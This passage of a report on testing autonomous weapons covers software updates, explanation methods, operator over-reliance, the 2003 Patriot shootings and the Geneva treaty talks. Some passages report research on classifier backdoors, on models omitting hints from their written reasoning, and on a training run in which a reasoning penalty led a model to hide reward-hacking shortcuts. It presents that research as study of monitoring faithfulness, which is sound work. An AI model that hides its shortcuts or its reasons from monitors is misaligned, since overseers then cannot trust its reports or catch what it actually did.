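American warships have received combat software patches during deployment, and armed forces can give drones new behaviours overnight, according to *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. On the strictest view, every new version is a different, untested weapon. If each version of the munition needs 600 trials without a failure and the manufacturer issues a new version every month, testers need 7,200 such trials a year.

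Some software changes don't invalidate a robot's earlier trials. If engineers alter only the fuel display and have kept its code separate from the targeting code, those trials remain good evidence about targeting. Retraining the recognition software, however, can change the robot's response to any signal. The Department of Defense's manual notes that training on the same data more than once can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to run on other hardware.

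Testers usually rerun old tests on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. This is quick, especially in simulation, but developers gradually learn what the old tests contain. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a manufacturer submits 20 versions in turn, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and each must complete 300 fresh trials without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Anyone who sees only the successful test would overestimate the robot's reliability, so testers should publish or at least record the number of attempts.

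Better simulation could make retesting cheaper. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon test weapons repeatedly during development using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies. The Pentagon agreed, and as of March 2026 it planned to revise its policies by the end of the year. Testers still need field trials to show that a digital twin behaves like the real weapon after each change.

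A robot that keeps learning has no fixed version to retest. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might barely notice the change until a mission required the vehicle to cross bare earth. Such a system can also forget what it learned in training about rare but important situations, because it seldom encounters them in use. An army that wants to rely on test results should switch learning off during missions or limit it to something minor.

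### What armed forces do not publish

Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. No armed force appears to have published how many wrong attacks an autonomous weapon made in a stated number of trials, along with the test conditions and software version. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate a bound on the rate of wrong attacks. More has been published than usual about the AARGM-ER's three tests, but "performance discrepancies" could mean anything from a faulty motor to an attack on the wrong radar. The hazard analysis of the uncrewed aircraft counts issues but gives no rate of failure in flight. Results for the newest kinds of AI may be even scarcer, because the Pentagon's 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

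The American test office also has fewer people to produce such evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts there in 2025, and troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the source of that warning, found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of fast-track weapons programmes, but had only 15 on its list in February 2026.

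The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns against waste and secrecy in government, says the office had cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. POGO also reports that on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. The reports were still online on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has posted links to them.

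Armed forces have good reason to keep secret which signals confuse a munition. Without revealing those signals, they could still publish how many trials they held, how they chose the conditions, what they counted as a failure and how many earlier versions had failed.

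## Testing explanations and the people who use them

An army that relies on explanations has to test whether the reason on an operator's screen is the real one and whether the operator can use it. Trials that measure how often a munition attacks the wrong radar do not show either.

### Four ways to explain one match

Suppose the munition's software is a trained network that takes four measurements of a radio signal: its frequency, the interval between pulses, the length of each pulse and the time the antenna takes to rotate. The network turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and the munition treats anything above 0.8 as an enemy radar. It gives a weather radar 0.94, and an engineer wants to know why. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

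The engineer could highlight the inputs that influenced the score most. One way to find them is to replace each measurement in turn with a typical value and run the network again.

| Measurement replaced | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse interval | 0.41 | −0.53 |
| Frequency | 0.70 | −0.24 |
| Pulse length | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Rotation time | 0.94 | 0 |

The display would highlight the pulse interval strongly and the frequency more faintly. For a picture, the same method produces a saliency map, which colours the areas that mattered most. Highlighting shows which inputs mattered, but not which values would have led to a different decision. It can also miss inputs that mattered. If frequency and pulse length were each enough to produce a match, replacing either one alone would barely change the score, so both would look unimportant.

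A simplified stand-in is a second model, small enough to read, that imitates the network. The engineer makes 1,000 altered copies of the weather radar's signal, records the network's decision on each, and fits a short rule to the results, such as "attack if the pulse interval is between 0.9 and 1.1 milliseconds and the frequency is between 2.7 and 3.0 gigahertz". If the rule matches the network's decision on 970 of the copies, it is a 97% accurate imitation. But the other 30 might all resemble one make of airport radar, and a tester would want to know how the network treats that radar. The rule also describes the network only for signals similar to the weather radar's.

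A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision: "The munition would have ignored this signal if the pulse interval had been 1.12 milliseconds instead of 1.0." This suits operators because it is short and gives them something to check. However, there are usually many such changes, and the one shown may be impossible for a real radar.

Systems built on language models can also write out their reasoning, for example that the pulse interval fits an enemy radar and that the signal came from near a known battery. Such explanations are the easiest to read but probably the hardest to verify. A language model generates text one likely piece at a time, and this does not guarantee that the reasons it writes are the ones that determined its answer. If it is only describing the output of a separate classifier, its explanation may be little more than a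 guess.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

To test an explanation, engineers change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Suppose they try this on 200 matches that the display attributes to the pulse interval. Changing the interval undoes 190 of the matches, and changing the frequency undoes 60. The explanation is usually right about the interval, but in 30% of cases it omits the frequency, which also affected the match.

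The altered signals have to be realistic. A network may respond oddly to a combination of frequency and pulse length that no radar produces, because its training data contained no such signal, and testers could mistake the odd response for evidence about the original decision. Testers can also scramble the network's internal numbers and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

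*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes a security tool that works by altering causes. Someone who tampers with a classifier's training can give it a backdoor, which makes it answer wrongly whenever a picture contains a certain trigger, such as a patch of colour. The tool, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps a person guess what the trigger looks like and test the guess on other pictures. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors. The work also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so an enemy who did not plant the backdoor might still exploit it.

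Explanations can sometimes correct mistakes too. Turek describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it relied on in training. On a set of pictures of similar aircraft, this raised accuracy slightly, from 87.5% to 88.9%.

Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by planting a cause themselves. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the test still works.

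Training can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

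In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the silence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An army could make the same mistake with good intentions. If officers mark down a planning system whenever its stated reasons look unlawful, they may get a system that states lawful reasons and proposes the same plans. It would be safer to grade only the plans, so that the written reasoning remains useful as evidence.

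Shah and Farquhar (2026) are more optimistic about written reasoning. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, they believe that their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the view that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Their optimism may be compatible with the results above. A model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out the steps has to write something close to the real steps, but it can follow a hint or take an easy shortcut without writing anything about it. Before relying on a system's written reasoning, testers could change one step and see whether the conclusion changes.

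### Measuring whether an operator understands a machine

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader understand the machine. Researchers test whether it does by asking people to predict what the machine will do next, spot its errors, or decide case by case whether to follow it.

In the last test, the total number of correct decisions can be misleading. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. An operator who accepts everything is right 90 times without contributing anything. A second operator accepts 80 of the right recommendations and only 1 of the wrong ones, and so makes 80 + 9 = 89 correct decisions. The first operator has the higher total but would let every wrong attack through. Researchers should therefore report over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations, here 10 out of 10 against 1 out of 10) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right ones,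 here 0 out of 90 against 10 out of 90), especially since the two errors have very different consequences when weapons are involved.

People can predict a machine well without knowing when it is wrong. Turek mentions a study in which radiologists used a program that looks for collapsed lungs and explains each answer by showing similar cases from its training. The radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at telling whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Asking people how much they trust a machine is an even weaker test, because they may trust it for bad reasons.

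DARPA tried to find out on a large scale whether explanations help users. It conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its teams developed models that people can read directly, networks that learn more explainable features, and stand-in models that approximate opaque ones. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the teams assessed the results by measuring users' understanding, trust and performance.

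Turek reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

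That last finding is encouraging for human control, because those are the cases in which a weapon most needs supervision. The finding about effort is less encouraging, since an operator under fire can spare little of it. Turek also reports that letting users give a system advice increased their trust far more than explanations alone, though more trust in a weapon would be good only if the weapon deserved it. In a study of self-driving cars, the advice also improved safety.

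### What a good explanation failed to do by itself

*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues on a DARPA-funded team, shows how hard it can be to explain a program so that people understand it. The team first had 124 people watch a program play a simple war game, in which it controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the program expected from each choice, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. At each of 14 decisions they predicted what the program would do next, and at the end of the two-hour session they described how they thought it worked.

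Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. The reward bars helped more with predictions than the saliency maps did. However, success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group clearly improved with practice. A soldier who had watched a robot with such explanations for two hours might therefore describe it better but still fail to predict its next move.

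Dodge and colleagues then suspected that the program was hard to understand because it had no model of the game to explain. They built another program that plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves, and showed the tree to 11 people. A second group of 11 saw a version without the look-ahead. The first group made 48 comments that used the explanations to describe the program's reasoning, and the second group made 20. The full tree explained each decision completely and faithfully, but it was so large that the researchers had to redesign the display repeatedly before people could use it.

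Changing what people did with the explanation produced the biggest improvement. The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to help units learn from exercises, and Dodge and colleagues adapted it for AI. Participants wrote down what they thought the program should do, watched what it did, and explained the difference. In the final study, everyone had the same explanations, but only some went through the review. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 reports of flaws in the program's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct.

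The result is useful to armed forces, which already know how to run such reviews. It supports Wood's view that operators need to train with a particular system, although the training here worked by helping participants make better use of explanations. The participants were experienced gamers studying replays at their own pace, so the method would suit a crew preparing to use a munition, or reviewing what it did afterwards, much better than an operator with ten seconds to stop it.

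### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have studied what a robot's display should show during a mission. Their scheme has three levels: what the robot is doing and plans to do, its reasons, and the outcomes it predicts, with their uncertainty. In 2016, Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues tested these levels on people directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the reasons added, and eight with the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty added as well.

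The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The more the display showed, the better participants performed and the more they trusted the program. They did not take longer or have a heavier workload. This may be partly because the errors came from facts that participants could compare with the program's reasons. If the recommendation and the reasons had both come from the same faulty sensor, more detail might have helped much less.

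In another Army experiment, Julia Wright and colleagues found that reasons can be too detailed. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while a program suggested changes of route, about a third of them wrong. People who saw the program's reasons showed less automation bias, accepting fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none. More detailed reasons, shown to a third group, reduced automation bias less than the simpler ones did.

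Studies of language models also give reasons for caution. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

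So an explanation can reduce or increase over-reliance. It seems more likely to reduce it when it contains something people can check against what they know or can see, such as a source, an inconsistency or a mistaken assumption about the commander's intent. A fluent account with nothing to check mostly makes the machine look competent. None of these experiments involved the risk of killing someone. That risk might make operators more careful, or more anxious to share the decision with a machine.

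Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that explanation dashboards complicate an operator's display, which can itself compromise control. Trusting a system too little is also dangerous. An operator who has seen ten false warnings may ignore the eleventh, or switch off a defence that would have saved the ship.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

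The American Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen in 2003 although people were supervising it. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* traces the trouble to the 1970s. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

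That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for people to manage every step. The Army came to trust the mode. Hawley warned of the risks of such automation in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the Army to be cautious, and it went on to reduce the crews' training and experience.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several problems that compounded one another.

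Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

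That officer failed the most basic test of understanding a machine, which is predicting what it will do next. The officer lacked one fact, that a ready launcher fires in this mode. An explanation of why the software had reported a missile could also have helped if it had revealed the interference, but crews had neither the time to read one nor enough training to doubt the system. A general later described a crew's working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, the Army expected crews to trust the system without question, and its training emphasised rote drills.

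US Patriot units fired on 11 tracks during the invasion, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles, which they engaged successfully, and two (18%) were the friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if each engagement was independent. The 18% also leaves out friendly aircraft that flew past the batteries safely. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) mentions a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

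Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's weapons testing, put much of the blame on the rules. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, he pointed out that the allies controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was theirs. He argued that a system that could not tell aircraft from missiles needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Such rules would have increased control before use without requiring crews to understand the system better.

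After the second shooting, Patriot units could fire only with the Air Force's specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Army later added more oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, it had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

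Hawley does not reject automation, and thinks a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. But people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening in time, and Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably. The danger extends beyond Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes how a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

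### Estimating how much a person contributes

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, holds that people need capacities, information and authority as well as the right place in the causal chain. The officer who readied the launchers was in the right place and had the authority, but lacked a crucial piece of information.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on a person's contribution. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a weapon is equally likely to attack or hold fire, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if the outcome is certain, it is 0. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object and Z be what finally happens to it. The human share is

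H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. In their example the operator always has the final word, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the operator.

If the machine classifies half of all objects as targets and the operator is equally likely to overrule either classification, H(Z) is 1 bit, and the share depends only on how often the operator follows the machine.

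| How often the operator follows the machine | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

An operator who approves every recommendation contributes nothing on this measure, even if the procedure requires that approval. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. An operator who tosses a coin agrees with the machine half the time and gets a share of 100%, while someone who overrules it once in a hundred cases gets only 8%, even if each intervention prevents a massacre. The model therefore measures influence, which is necessary for control, but not whether people use it well.

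Douer and Meyer also calculate the share that an ideally rational operator would have, based on the sensitivity of person and machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. A rational operator relies less on a machine if its designers weighed the possible errors very differently from the operator, for instance by treating a missed target as much worse than a dead civilian. The operator's share can then rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even if the machine is more sensitive.

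On this model, a person in the loop who must approve each attack can have the same share as a person on the loop who can only veto it, because both have the same information and make the same choice. But the model leaves out time. If a veto expires after ten seconds, a slow operator may have no influence over the attack, whereas an attack that requires approval cannot proceed until the operator gives it.

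*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests the model in a laboratory. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Half had an easy version, in which good and defective items differed clearly, and half had a hard one. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate computer aid, which was right 87% of the time, and 100 with a poor one, which was right 69% of the time.

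| Student's task and aid | Ideal human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor aid | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task, accurate aid | 12% | 46% |
| Easy task, poor aid | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, accurate aid | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when students with the hard task had the accurate aid. They should have almost always followed the aid, but they kept overruling it and so did worse with it than it would have done alone. If they made both kinds of error equally often, their sensitivity with the aid corresponds to about 84% correct answers, compared with 87% for the aid alone. This is the reverse of automation bias, and a rule requiring operators to have a large share in every decision could make it more common.

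These results don't justify removing operators from better machines, because the students were judging rectangles for points, everything they knew came from the same simple task, and no enemy was trying to deceive the aid. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. An operator who sees only the munition's score can do little except agree or guess, but one who also has a live picture of the radar site might notice the school bus beside the antenna.

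Douer and Meyer warn that people may be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced, becoming what some researchers call "moral crumple zones". An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the second Patriot shooting for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unjustified, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A low calculated share of responsibility for the people at the controls would not excuse everyone, though. In the weapon example, the calculation starts when the machine is already scanning for targets, so it leaves out the people who chose the automatic mode, shortened the training and wrote the rules of engagement.

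## What laws, military policies and treaty drafts require

Law and military policy mostly address people who act before an attack, such as those who buy a weapon, choose its modes, train its crews and write the rules of engagement. Many states have a legal duty to examine a weapon before they use it, and some armed forces have rules about how well operators must understand it. States meeting in Geneva have argued about whether an international text should require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

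### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Türkiye and India have not. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the Group of Governmental Experts on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

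Reviewers cannot apply Article 36 without knowing how a weapon behaves, although the article does not mention predictability or explainability. For the loitering munition that homes in on radars, they would need to know which signals trigger an attack, including civilian ones, how often it selected the wrong target in trials, and where those trials took place. They would also need to know whether it stays within its limits on area and time, and what it does if it loses its radio link. They could then, for example, approve it for use in a desert and forbid its use near airports. Reviewers would have no basis for such a condition if nobody knew which civilian transmitters the munition confuses with its target.

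A review covers only the version of the weapon that reviewers examined, so states have to decide when an update needs a new review. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, recommended reviewing any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred the word "material", a standard that weapons lawyers already use. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the provision and Russia called it redundant, according to another United Nations transcript. Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion to ask whether a change alters the circumstances in which a state can lawfully use the weapon.

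Under all these thresholds, a state could skip a needed review because it wrongly expected a change to have no significant effect. Engineers who retrain a munition's recognition software may not know how this affects its choice of targets until testers have tried the new version. It would be safer to retest after any change to the targeting software and let the lawyers decide from the results whether they need to review the weapon again.

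The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete the second phrase so that the reviews could become a binding rule. By September the draft said that states "must" conduct them, but only in accordance with their own obligations. In a United Nations session on 4 September, Türkiye put on record that it accepted this wording on the understanding that it gave states outside the protocol no new duties.

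### American and allied policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting.

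Its testing rules require testers to show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt its operator for instructions. After later changes to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

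These rules support predictability much more than explainability. A display showing "armed, searching, link lost" might satisfy the rule on interfaces without explaining any attack. In some cases, people need this status information most. The officer in the second Patriot shooting of 2003 did not know that in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. Clear status displays and procedures are meant to prevent such ignorance.

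A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles can avoid this review, because the directive exempts weapons that operators supervise and that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. A loitering munition would need approval if it has no radio link. If an operator chooses each target, the directive treats the munition as semi-autonomous and exempts it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

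In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI, including that it be "traceable" and "reliable". "Traceable" means that personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's principles, which combine explainability with traceability, also require each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them. British policy requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to gain it.

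These policies can reasonably rely on the word "appropriate", since a tester and a commander need different explanations. But nobody can check compliance until someone writes down, for each weapon, what each person must understand about it.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" can also affect contracts. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, which says OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the quotation is accurate, the clause may rule out very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than control, and the American government denies that the law of war requires human control.

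### Four words in the Geneva text

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block agreement. The Group of Governmental Experts had until September 2026 to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text repeatedly.

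An early draft called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In December 2025 the Chair circulated a version that said "adequately anticipated and controlled" instead. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, asked for the earlier language back because it considered the four properties essential to meaningful human control. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that other observers raised the same concern at an online meeting on 28 January 2026. The Chair told them that the changes to that part were partly meant to streamline the text and avoid duplication.

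The words returned in June in a new rolling text. The Chair circulated it on 5 June and incorporated it into the draft final report of 7 July, according to the Chair's chronology in a United Nations transcript. In August the ICRC said paragraph 39(c) of that draft required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Chair removed "explainable" on 3 September. The report that the Group then adopted contains none of the four properties, according to Human Rights Watch.

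| Version | What it required | Properties named |
|---|---|---|
| Early rolling text | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible | All four |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible | None |
| Rolling text, 5 June 2026, and draft report, 7 July, paragraph 39(c) | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in operation and functioning | All four |
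| Chair's suggestions, debated on 2 September, paragraph 40(c) | The same properties, without "adequately" | All four |
| Revised draft report, 3 September, paragraph 39(c) | "Adequately" reliable; also predictable and traceable | Three, without explainability |
| Adopted report, 4 September | People can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects | None |

The paragraph numbers changed as the Chair added and deleted provisions. The provision on legal reviews was paragraph 39 on 2 September, 38 on 3 September and 37 on 4 September. The report is dated 4 September because the Chair stopped the clock that evening, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

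The Chair also recorded that a weapon meets the report's description of an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with both a fully autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator decides would therefore presumably qualify. In the Chair's reading, the exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" applies only if people have themselves identified the group, such as a particular formation of vehicles. It does not apply when a commander sends a munition to find any radar of a certain type, because the commander has chosen a category of target, not a specific group.

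### Why states disagreed about the words

Most of the states that commented on the provision in early September wanted to keep at least some of the four words. Mexico said the words provided a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when estimating civilian harm, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Ukraine called the requirement "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user or commander must want a reliable and predictable weapon.

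Australia, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Türkiye pointed out that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and for any complex system, including a human operator. This was a good reason to add a qualifier, but not to delete the word. Pakistan, one of the firmest supporters of the provision, said it was not seeking absolute predictability either.

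On 3 September, the United States said it preferred to delete the provision, mainly because of its terminology, but was willing to keep working on it. It also wanted the text to specify that such measures serve compliance with international humanitarian law. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to that law, and it objected to "traceable" in particular. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair acknowledged that some delegations thought the words were not agreed legal terms and had no shared meaning.

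The complaint about unclear meaning was partly justified. Pakistan defended "traceable" because it could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without it. The day before, the United Kingdom had responded to a similar reading by saying that, in technical use, the word generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. It proposed keeping only "explainable". A delegate from Nottingham University offered definitions of all four words, which would have addressed the complaint more directly than deleting them.

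The objection that these terms do not appear in existing law is weaker. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security accepted that no treaty on the law of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but pointed out that the duties of proportionality and precaution depend on foresight. Pakistan had argued in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets current challenges, not whether its wording already appears in the law.

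The United States could reject words in the Geneva treaty talks that it uses in its own policy without contradicting itself, because a government can revise or waive its own policy much more easily than a treaty. But it can hardly call "traceable" and "reliable" meaningless after adopting them for its own forces.

Member states settled the final wording at an evening meeting on 4 September, so it is hard to say who insisted on the last deletions. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the report as a whole. In the public reading of paragraph 39 the day before, Russia asked only for simpler wording on testing, while the United States and Israel favoured deleting the provision that contained the four words. Each of them could have blocked the report because it had to be adopted by consensus.

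### Control, judgement and the list of limits

States disagreed similarly about "human judgement and control". In 2025 the United States said human control was a new term that the law does not require and that states interpret differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations considered too weak.

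The Chair then suggested "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon throughout its operation, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only "judgment", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

The practical effect depends more on the measures listed under that phrase. In the December draft, they included limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks, a ban on learning that significantly changes the mission without human intervention, and ways to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC regarded these measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although their details would vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, so states already had a good deal of freedom. Israel saw the measures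 as practical tools that states may use in particular circumstances, and Canada said they were not cumulative obligations.

The ICRC has the better argument on limits to area and time, because they often make it possible to foresee a weapon's effects. A commander who is allowed to omit them may still have a duty to anticipate those effects, but will find it much harder to fulfil. Other measures need more flexibility. For instance, a way to deactivate a weapon in flight would be of little use for a projectile that reaches its target in two seconds.

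### The ICRC's proposed ban

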